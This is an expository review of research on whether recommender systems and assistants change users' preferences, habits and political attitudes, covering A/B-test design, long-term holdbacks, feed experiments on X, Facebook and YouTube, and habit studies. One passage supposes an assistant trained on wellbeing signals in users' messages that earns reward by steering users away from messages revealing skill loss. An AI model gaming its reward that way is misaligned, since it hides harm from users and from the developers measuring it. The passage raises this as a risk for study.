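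Judging by the natural shift allows people to change, but only as far as they would have changed anyway. This standard also fails on clickbait, because a reader whose preferences shifted naturally has never seen any and still trusts the headlines. The 2022 penalty adds together the real-time, initial and natural-shift objectives, and two of those three favour clickbait in this case. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait might therefore, depending on the weights, return to it after the designer adds the penalty.

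The constrained objective is safe in all four cases because it mostly does nothing. Myopic reward avoids introducing Bob to conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, it shows him more because it serves the preferences he already has. It also pushes Derek into poetry and generally makes the system less capable.

The difficulty with privileged reward is knowing which version of the person to privilege. Bob's case and Diana's have the same numbers, with tired Diana corresponding to natural Bob, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, as each row of the table does. Yet many people would side with natural Bob and energized Diana. To act on that view, a designer has to judge the two cases separately.

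### Only what every version would accept

The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal, and it tries to avoid choosing between versions of a person. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function that the person could come to have scores it at least as high as doing nothing. In symbols, with EU_θ(π) for the total score that policy π can expect from the person in state θ, the condition is

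EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

The rule permits some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but both of them and the undecided Taylor think staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career, but doesn't determine which.

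Bob's case shows how strict the test is. His natural self scores every step of influence below being left alone, so a policy that influenced him even once would fail. A policy that nudged Diana would fail too. In three of the table's four cases, the only policy that passes is inaction, and in the reader's case it is the default of showing news.

The condition also covers every state that some policy could bring about, including states nobody would want to create. If a tutor could turn a student into someone who despises mathematics, that version of the student would rate lessons as worse than no lessons and so veto ordinary teaching, even if the tutor never intended to produce it. The more ways a system can change people, the more versions of them can veto its help. To escape this, a designer would have to rule out some versions of the person as illegitimate, which is the judgement the rule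 was meant to avoid.

Carroll and colleagues see a trade-off that no objective removes. A designer can be cautious and risk building a system that rarely acts, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. If no action passes their test, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

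## How slow change in users is measured

Carroll and colleagues tested their penalty on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. With real people, someone first has to measure how their preferences change. Companies usually measure the effects of product changes with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one and compares the two groups' behavior. These tests are good at finding sudden effects on clicks but poor at finding slow effects on people.

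### Short tests and small effects

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a new feed makes people slightly more irritable each week, by 0.01 standard deviations. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people ordinarily differ.) Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of reporting one that isn't there. For an effect of d standard deviations, that requires about

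people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where an arm is one of the groups being compared.

| Length of test | Effect by the end | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.02 | about 39,000 |
| 4 weeks | 0.04 | about 9,800 |
| 12 weeks | 0.12 | about 1,090 |
| 50 weeks | 0.50 | about 63 |

A large platform can easily find 39,000 users, though outside researchers rarely can. But an effect of 0.02 looks too small to matter, and the platform cannot tell from the two-week result whether the effect will keep growing. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, the effect after two weeks is 0.019 instead of 0.020, but it never exceeds 0.1. The two-week test would need nearly 16 million people per arm to distinguish a drift that levels off from one that continues.

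Running a test for longer helps measure slow change mainly because the change has had time to grow. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, studied 500 tests at YouTube and found that 14 days of data narrowed the margin of error for daily active users by only 24% compared with one day. Someone who visits every day this week will probably do so next week too, so more days with the same people add little information. Enrolling new users each day would have narrowed the margin by 73%, but then nobody would stay in one arm of the test long enough to change.

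Li and Yu's formula for planning tests assumes "no learning effects", meaning the treatment has the same effect every day. Under that assumption, doubling the number of users always improves a test at least as much as doubling its length. A team that follows this rule will tend to run short tests on many people, which is the wrong choice for measuring an effect that grows slowly.

### What a click count misses

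Even a long test can mislead if it records only behaviour. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft test that replaced the Outlook.com button on the company's news homepage with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks rose 28% on that button, 27% on the one next to it and 4.7% across the whole page. The gain on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people clicked the button expecting Outlook.com, then tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early. In another test, a bug showed people a blank page, and the page's view count rose sharply as they kept refreshing it.

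Sadeghi and colleagues use *novelty effect* for a response that fades as people get used to a change, and *primacy effect* for one that grows as they adopt it. A short test overstates the lasting response in the first case and understates it in the second.

People can also encounter both versions. Many tests assign browsers, identified by a small stored file called a cookie, instead of people. Facebook (2016) reported that slightly over half of its users had more than one cookie in July 2015, so one person could be in both arms. This pulls the measured difference towards zero. Suppose that people in the treated arm spend 70% of their time on the new feed, and people in the control arm spend 30% on it because of their other devices. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the test shows only 40% of the full effect. The 50-week test above would then need about 390 people per arm instead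 of 63. Friends who send each other videos from their feeds can also expose each other to the other version's videos, and assigning accounts instead of cookies doesn't prevent that.

### Holding a group back for a long time

The simplest way to measure slow change is a *holdback*, a random group that stays on a different version for months or years while everyone else uses the standard one. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest, which the music service Pandora ran on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups heard different numbers of ads while a larger control group kept the usual schedule, and each listener stayed in the same group throughout.

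Among Pandora listeners, the gap in listening between groups given different numbers of ads grew gradually and mostly settled after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ads reduced hours of listening by about 0.02% at first and about 0.07% by the end. Goli and colleagues calculate that a test of a month or two could have understated the long-run effect threefold. In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1%. Only about 18% of that reduction came from people listening less on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or not at all, so a score based only on the current session would have missed most of it.

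The test probably understates the effect. The heaviest schedule had four times as many ad slots as the lightest, but its listeners heard only 84% more ads per hour because advertisers left some slots empty and Pandora changed the schedule only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening.

These results show that a response to a product can take a year to develop, but not what changed in the listeners. Goli and colleagues suggest that people may need time to notice how many ads they hear, and that listening less weakens the habit of listening. A holdback cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures the combined effect of current and past ads.

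### Treating two groups differently, then identically

Engineers at Google found a way to separate the two. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied how people become less inclined to click on search ads ("ads blindness") or more inclined to ("ads sightedness"). Their method has three stages:

1. In the *pre-period*, both groups see the same thing, to check that they start out alike.
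2. In the treatment period, which usually lasted about three months, one group sees the changed version.
3. In the *post-period*, both groups see the same thing again.

Any difference that remains in the post-period must come from what people learned during the treatment. For example, suppose both groups click on ads in 10% of searches, and one group then sees twice as many ads for three months. If that group clicks in only 9.5% of searches once both groups see the same ads again, the gap of half a percentage point is learned blindness.

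Hohnhold and colleagues found that a long A/B test couldn't replace this design, because the learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate one. A slight change in the immediate effect, caused by the season or a software update, can hide the learned effect.

To avoid waiting months for the post-period, the experiment adds a second group that also receives the changed version but consists of different people each day. These people have spent nearly all their time on the old version. Only the first group is used to the changed version, so the difference between the groups each day shows the learning as it happens. The daily reshuffling, which resembles Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, keeps the second group from forming a habit.

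Across ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click shifted more and more slowly as it approached a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper that the post summarizes, attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on before, judged by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. Google later cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

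That is Google's own account, but its researchers tested whether their method was producing the effect. When asked whether the results might merely reflect a bias in long-lived cookies, they answered that there was no reason for such a bias to vary with ad quality. Google had a commercial reason to look for this change, because blindness to ads costs it money. The same design could detect a habit that raises revenue, but a company that found one would have less reason to undo it.

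Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that needs no extra groups. It subtracts the control group's change since the first week from the treated group's change over the same period. If the treated group falls from 12 clicks to 9 while the control group falls from 10 to 9, the learned effect is −3 − (−1) = −2. The method works on an ordinary A/B test and gives a more precise estimate than many small groups would. But the estimate can also reflect a treatment that works differently at weekends or at Christmas, and it leaves out whatever people learn in the first week.

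Personalized products make the post-period harder to interpret. Suppose two groups use different feeds for three months and then return to the same ranking model. The model still has each person's history from those months, so it will recommend more arguments to people who were shown more of them. The groups would behave differently even if nobody's taste had changed. To find out whether people's tastes have changed, the researcher has to give both groups the same list of items or clear the history first. An assistant that remembers past conversations poses the same problem.

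### Questions, tasks and records

Offering both groups the same list is a simple *behavioural test*. Such tests measure what people do in a fixed situation, while surveys record what they say about themselves. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used both in a trial in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants answered survey questions before the first session, after every session and at the end. They then did a task of finding new uses for a household item. The researchers led them to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, and counted how many of the assistant's impossible suggestions they accepted. Someone may sincerely deny relying on an assistant too much and still accept such suggestions.

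The five-day trial was designed to have at least a 90% chance of detecting effects of 0.30 standard deviations. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations a week would take 30 weeks to reach that size, so a trial this short can detect only changes that appear quickly.

A *panel* follows the same people over a long period without assigning them to anything. It can record ordinary use for years, but it has no randomized comparison group, so its results can be misleading. Goli and colleagues analysed Pandora's records with several standard statistical methods for data without random assignment. The results suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

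Outside researchers also need access to the records. In *data donation*, users give researchers copies of their histories or chats. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues report in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) that donated chats are becoming more available, but that private companies still own most long-term records of people's conversations with chatbots. Donors choose to take part, so they may not be typical users, and they may share more private detail than they meant to. But donated histories let researchers look back at months of use that began before the study did.

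### What can pass for a change, or hide one

Recommendations shape the records that researchers use to infer preferences, which is why Carroll and colleagues' model of users accounts for what was on each list. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes using the algorithm's randomness to estimate effects. If the system picked an argument for somebody by chance and could have picked a cycling video, that showing is a tiny experiment on one person. Averaging many of these experiments can reveal how a feature of the content affects users, even without data on their characteristics. But a single video has a very small lasting effect. If it shifts a taste by 0.001 standard deviations, detecting the shift takes nearly 16 million showings of each kind, by the formula above.

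A before-and-after comparison also counts natural shifts as effects of the system, such as the changes in goals that Mitchell and colleagues expect as people grow older or their circumstances change. A control group fixes this only if it is not exposed to what is being studied. In the five-day trial, a control group used an assistant that was not personalized, so Akbulut and colleagues could conclude that several changes came from repeated exposure rather than personalization. But everyone in the trial talked to an assistant, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of those conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

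Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, can create an apparent change or hide a real one. Suppose 100 users score 2 on a scale of dependence on an assistant and 100 score 4, for an average of 3. If 50 of the less dependent users leave because the assistant's flattery annoys them, the average among the rest rises to 3.33, although nobody has become more dependent. At Pandora, Goli and colleagues worried about the opposite error, because the listeners who most disliked ads may have left first, making the remaining group seem more tolerant than the original one. Researchers can avoid this problem for clicks or hours by counting everyone originally assigned and recording a zero for anyone who has left. They can't do the same for loneliness, because they don't know how lonely someone is after that person stops answering. Akbulut and colleagues sent reminders and excluded anyone who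 missed a session, so their results describe people willing to return every day.

Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Akbulut and colleagues presented their first survey as an eligibility check and explained the study's purpose only at the end. But hiding the purpose doesn't stop people from reacting to being watched. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. Users in a company's holdback usually aren't aware of a study they could react to, but the company usually measures only what they do in the app.

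What people do (their *revealed preferences*) often conflicts with what they say they want (their *stated preferences*), as with Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest. Neither is automatically correct, so collecting both over time is more useful than choosing one in advance. If a woman's viewing log shows her watching more arguments each month, the log alone can't show whether her taste has changed or a habit is growing. If she also says that she enjoys the arguments more, her taste has probably changed. If she increasingly says she wishes she didn't watch them, a growing habit is more likely.

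### What tests of language models leave out

Developers mostly test language models one conversation at a time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this misses harms that appear only across conversations. They give the example of a user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times. If this happens within a single conversation, the user may be curious, but if it happens once a week for ten weeks, the problem may be getting worse. The amount of text is about the same, so an evaluation that ignores the dates would treat the two cases alike. Mitchell and colleagues call for measures of how users change, datasets that follow people across many sessions, and training methods that use both.

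Existing methods do not measure slow change in users well. Controlled trials of chatbots typically last weeks, and even a 12-week trial would need more than a thousand people per arm to detect a drift of 0.01 a week. Users simulated by language models tend to become unrealistic over long periods and cannot reveal risks absent from the models' training data.

Some researchers hope to estimate a person's state from what they write instead of surveying them repeatedly. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a starting point that still needs validation, and they caution that a person who never mentions a problem may still have it. They propose a programme of work but do not test it.

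They also suggest using these estimates as rewards in training, for example by scoring signs in users' messages that their skills are declining. This would extend the score beyond a single reply. The assistant's behaviour would also affect its reward through what users write, which by Everitt and colleagues' criterion can give it an incentive to influence their writing. An assistant could then earn the reward by helping people keep their skills, or by steering them away from the kinds of message that reveal the loss. To tell which had happened, developers would need another measure that is not used in training.

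## Field experiments on feeds and political attitudes

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different rankings of a social media feed and then surveyed them about politics. The surveys usually cover opinions on particular issues, such as immigration or gun control, and *affective polarization*, which means feeling colder towards the opposing party than towards one's own. Researchers often measure this polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Somebody who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points.

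The experiments give strong evidence that engagement ranking changes which posts people see, but weaker evidence that those posts then change people. Several of the largest studies detected no change.

### What engagement ranking puts on the screen

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with tweets from a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Readers were reacting to particular tweets, and those feelings may pass within hours, so they are weak evidence of lasting change.

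The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, and they explored a feed ranked by the answers. Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones (by 0.06), but they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets (by 0.18).

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, made a similar comparison on X in 2023. Hundreds of volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their algorithmic feed and in their chronological one. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11% and 27%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the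 algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33% and 32%.

Results from Meta's platforms were more mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election campaign. These users then saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

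It is also unclear how directly the pursuit of engagement favours hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A ranking that favours engagement would then show more political posts of every kind. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the training objective. X's algorithm adds posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, and Gauthier and colleagues note that its effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

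### Switching the algorithm off

The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram and changed what they saw, but it had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

Two companion experiments on Meta's platforms had the same outcome. One showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess, reports that all three changes left political attitudes unchanged. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the studies show the limits of altering a feed's algorithm to reduce polarization.

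Other researchers have since disputed whether the control period was normal. The control group used whatever default feed Meta was running around the election, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without researchers knowing. If Meta was holding back divisive posts at the time, the control group's feed was unusually mild, and the experiment would understate the effect of the ordinary one. The finding would still be correct for the feed as it was that autumn, but it would be a poor guide to the feed's effect in a quieter year.

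The experiments also tested only the removal of the algorithm. If an algorithmic feed has already changed someone's opinions and the change lasts, removing the algorithm for a while will not reverse it, and the study will show no effect.

### Switching it on

Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching feeds in both directions, because X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to a feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. Before the study, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

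Among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. They shifted by 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current news (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithm, switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero even in this larger group. Neither switch affected party allegiance or affective polarization.

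The researchers attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. When the researchers reconstructed chronological feeds after the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for these people than for those who had never switched. People who follow such accounts keep seeing their posts after turning the algorithm off, which could explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. It also means that part of the lasting change is in the list of accounts they follow. The researchers' experiment does not establish whether people's opinions would have stayed the same if they had lost their new follows.

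The study didn't test that explanation directly, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. The explanation relies on a comparison of two groups who had already chosen different feeds. The chronological group was somewhat older and better educated and used X more for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. The shift also came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

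This is still the best evidence from a real platform that switching on a feed's algorithm changes what people think about public affairs. It does not show that they are worse off. Their reported well-being did not change significantly, and a person who now cares more about inflation may feel they have learned something. The survey had no question about whether participants would endorse the change.

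### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues kept X's algorithm but changed the position of hostile political posts in people's feeds. They used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. A browser extension then reordered each person's feed as it loaded.

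The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to feeds in the first three. It recruited Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts, increasing the number by 23%.

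After the week of reordered feeds, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (from 0.17 to 4.79 colder). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects point in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

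The two effects were about equally large, although the extension moved about 85 posts per person per day down and only 11 up. That is hard to reconcile with an effect proportional to the number of posts moved. Either an extra hostile post matters more than a missing one, or the confidence intervals are too wide to show the difference.

The emotional effects were brief. In surveys that appeared inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. When the researchers asked after the experiment about emotions over the past week, they found no significant effect. Warmth towards the other party still differed in the closing survey, the day after the study ended. The researchers did not ask again later, so the experiment cannot show how long that difference lasted.

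### Five rankings for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to three platforms (Facebook, Reddit and X) and a much longer period, from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries, added two of their own, and compared the five with the platforms' default rankings. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

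Two of the rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of the two also moved down posts with insults or outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted average members of both parties would value. The fifth added articles from 95 reliable news sources with varied politics.

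Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap between people's own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points, because participants became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term growth of the gap in the United States, about 0.6 points a year, so the effect equals about two and a half years of growth. Two of the rankings had significant effects separately: the one that also demoted outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044).

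The rankings had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or well-being. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Users with the less polarizing feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Time spent on each platform changed by less than half a minute a day, and it increased on X.

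An effect this small could be due to chance. The researchers tested ten primary outcomes at a 5% significance threshold. If none of the effects were real and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance that at least one would appear significant. Chance is less likely here because the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the effect is similar in size to earlier ones. Stray and colleagues cite 2.1 points for Piccardi's experiment, and 0.96 points for an experiment by Levy in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side. Many participants didn't answer the later surveys, though the researchers found no sign that this differed between the rankings.

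### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Facebook and X mostly show posts that people scroll past. With video services, another worry is that each recommendation leads to a more extreme one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four studies with a total of 8,883 people, using a website they built to resemble YouTube.

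In three of these studies, people watched an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of four. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube and altered the mix. A *balanced* list had two videos on the same side as the one just watched and two on the other, while a *slanted* list had three on the same side and one on the other. People watched for 23 minutes on average. The researchers measured opinion on the issue with an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

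The slanted lists changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, the share of liberal videos was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced lists. The lists' effect on opinions was nearly always indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the same study, where conservatives moved 0.03 and one group of moderates moved 0.05, both in the conservative direction. A shift of 0.04 equals 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question in the index.

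Changing the mix of recommendations made little difference to people's views. This null result is informative because the experiment could detect persuasion by the videos. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one.

The remaining study tested the idea of a "rabbit hole". People watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more so. The sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on opinions than the others. Real YouTube recommendations didn't follow this pattern in the researchers' data, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. But those recommendations weren't personalized to each user's history, and the data were collected after changes YouTube made in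 2019, so earlier versions may have behaved differently.

The table lists what each experiment compared and which link in the harm claim it bears on.

| Experiment | People and duration | Comparison | Effect on attitudes | Link it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter users | Engagement ranking and chronological order | Worse feelings about the other side after reading (0.17 SD) | Whether engagement ranking selects divisive posts; whether users want them |
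| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 election campaign | Default algorithm and chronological order | None detected | Whether removing the algorithm changes users |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on; none when switched off | Which posts the algorithm selects; whether they change users |
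| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 10 days | Hostile posts moved up or down | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder or 2.1 warmer | Whether hostile posts change users |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms, up to 6 months | Five new rankings and the default | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller | Whether posts change users; to some extent, whether the change accumulates |
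| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people, about 23 minutes each | Slanted and balanced recommendations | None in most comparisons | Whether slanted recommendations change users |

### Why the effects are small

One explanation is that most of these experiments lasted for weeks or less, while people use feeds for years. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure. A shift too small to detect after one session could add up over hundreds, like the slow drift described in the previous section.

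But the longer experiments show little sign of such growth. Piccardi and colleagues found a difference of about 2 degrees after one week. At that rate, the difference would exceed 40 degrees after 20 weeks, whereas Stray and colleagues found 1.5 points in a study lasting up to six months. The comparison is rough because the interventions differed and Stray's extension worked only on desktop computers, while people mostly scroll on phones. Still, the results fit a shift that levels off early better than one that keeps growing. Stray and colleagues believe they measured the full effect, since users generally adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. This is not certain, because the Pandora listeners in the previous section took more than a year to adjust to ads.

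Another possibility is that people's attitudes had already formed. The participants in the X study were about 50 years old on average, and seven weeks of using a feed is unlikely to change a party loyalty held for decades. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary of that study, suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than political identity. This would explain why the algorithm affected views on Ukraine but not affective polarization. If so, feeds should have more influence on young people and on issues that are new to everyone. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, although they describe that analysis as exploratory.

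The experiments may also have changed the wrong thing. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that changing how much people see from each political side often does little, whereas reducing animosity has a measurable effect. That fits the null results on Meta's platforms and the result of Piccardi and colleagues. It fits Stray's experiment less well, because adding news reduced polarization as much as demoting outrage did.

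Experiments on individuals also miss a feed's effects on society as a whole. Suppose a feed makes everybody 1 degree colder towards the other party, and colder people write posts that make their readers colder by another 0.3 degrees. Those readers' posts add another 0.09 degrees, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 degrees. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people would measure only the initial 1 degree, because the people they read are still using the ordinary feed. Politicians and journalists may also write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards angry posts. This affects the control group as much as the treated group, so comparing the two cannot detect it. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to be positive for their rankings, but their experiment could not test this.

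Finally, ranking may have little effect on most people's politics. Many careful experiments have looked for an effect and found none. In addition to other experiments on Meta's platforms, Stray and colleagues list a null result from removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which a nudge led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes. These results are strong evidence against the claim that feeds quickly radicalize the typical user.

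These results are weaker evidence against harm to a small minority of users. If a feed moved 1% of its users by 0.5 on Liu's index, half the distance from the most liberal position to the most conservative, the average would change by only 0.005. None of the studies could reliably have detected a change that small, but on a service with two billion users, 1% is 20 million people.

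## Experiments on habit and compulsive use

A feed that doesn't change a person's politics may still change how often they open it. Economists call a product *habit-forming* if using it today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow, so someone who uses it less for a while should want it less afterwards. Coffee and jogging are habit-forming in this sense, which doesn't imply that a habit is bad.

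A person has a *self-control problem* if they plan to use something less and then don't. A man who watches an hour of chess videos every night, and is glad he does, has a habit but no self-control problem. A woman who always means to read on the train but scrolls instead has a self-control problem, even if today's scrolling has no effect on tomorrow's.

A diagnosis of clinical addiction requires much more than a habit. The World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder include losing control over gaming, putting it ahead of other activities and continuing despite harm, usually for at least a year. It lists no equivalent disorder for social media.

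Evidence of habit formation supports the claims that feeds change people and that the change accumulates, because habits build up with use. It doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Evidence of self-control problems comes closer to showing that, because it shows that people disapprove of their own behaviour.

### How features build a habit nobody planned

Infinite scroll loads more posts as the reader nears the bottom of the page. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Both remove a point where the person would have had to decide whether to continue, which amounts to raising the moreishness in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Push notifications, which appear on a phone while the app is closed, give people a reason to come back.

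A company can adopt habit-forming features such as autoplay without knowing anything about habits. Autoplay adds viewing time on the day a team turns it on, so it wins a two-week test and the team keeps it. If people then get used to opening the app in bed, there are more late-night sessions, and the ranking model learns which videos keep people watching at that hour. The habit is an incidental shift as long as training credits each video only with its own watch time, but it becomes an incentivized one if the company also chooses between versions of the system by how often people return.

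### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured habit formation and self-control problems in a randomized experiment they ran in 2020 with 1,933 American adults aged 18 to 64. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The Hamilton Project's policy summary, *Digital addiction* (2026), describes the experiment's two treatments, which the researchers tracked over three-week periods.

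In the *bonus* treatment, participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. During those weeks, they used the apps about 56 minutes a day less than the control group. Their use after the payments ended was the test of habit formation, because neither group then had a financial reason to cut back. The bonus group still used the apps about 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

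These numbers give a rough idea of how a habit grows and fades. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, each person has a habit stock h, which carries over part of their past use x:

next period's h = ρ × (h + x)

Each unit of h then adds k minutes to daily use. Setting ρ to 0.29 and k to 1.16 reproduces the two gaps that followed the bonus.

| Three-week period | Habit stock lower by | Daily use lower by |
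|---|---|---|
| Bonus in effect | 0 | 56 minutes |
| First period after it | 16 | 19 minutes |
| Second period after it | 10 | 12 minutes |
| Third period after it (projected) | 6 | 7 minutes |

The model has two adjustable parameters fitted to two observations, so its match with the table doesn't test it. The fitted values do suggest that a permanent feature that immediately adds 10 minutes of use a day would eventually add about 19, because extra use builds the habit stock and the stock increases use. The growth then levels off because the stock loses most of its content every three weeks. A two-week test would record the initial 10 minutes but not the later growth. Habits that take years to form would barely show up in an experiment of this length, so the levelling off may apply only to habits that form quickly.

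The researchers told participants three weeks in advance whether they would get the bonus. Anyone who understood that the apps were habit-forming could have started cutting back early to make the bonus easier to earn. From evidence of this kind, Allcott and colleagues conclude that people are inattentive to habit formation. If so, users overlook how today's session affects tomorrow's, an effect the myopic objective also leaves out.

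In the *limit* treatment, participants could set a daily time limit for each app, which they usually could not lift immediately. Over twelve weeks, the group with access to limits used the apps about 22 minutes a day less than the control group, or roughly 16%. This suggests that participants had trouble keeping to their plans, since a person who always did what they planned would gain nothing from a limit. Participants also only partly foresaw their own lapses.

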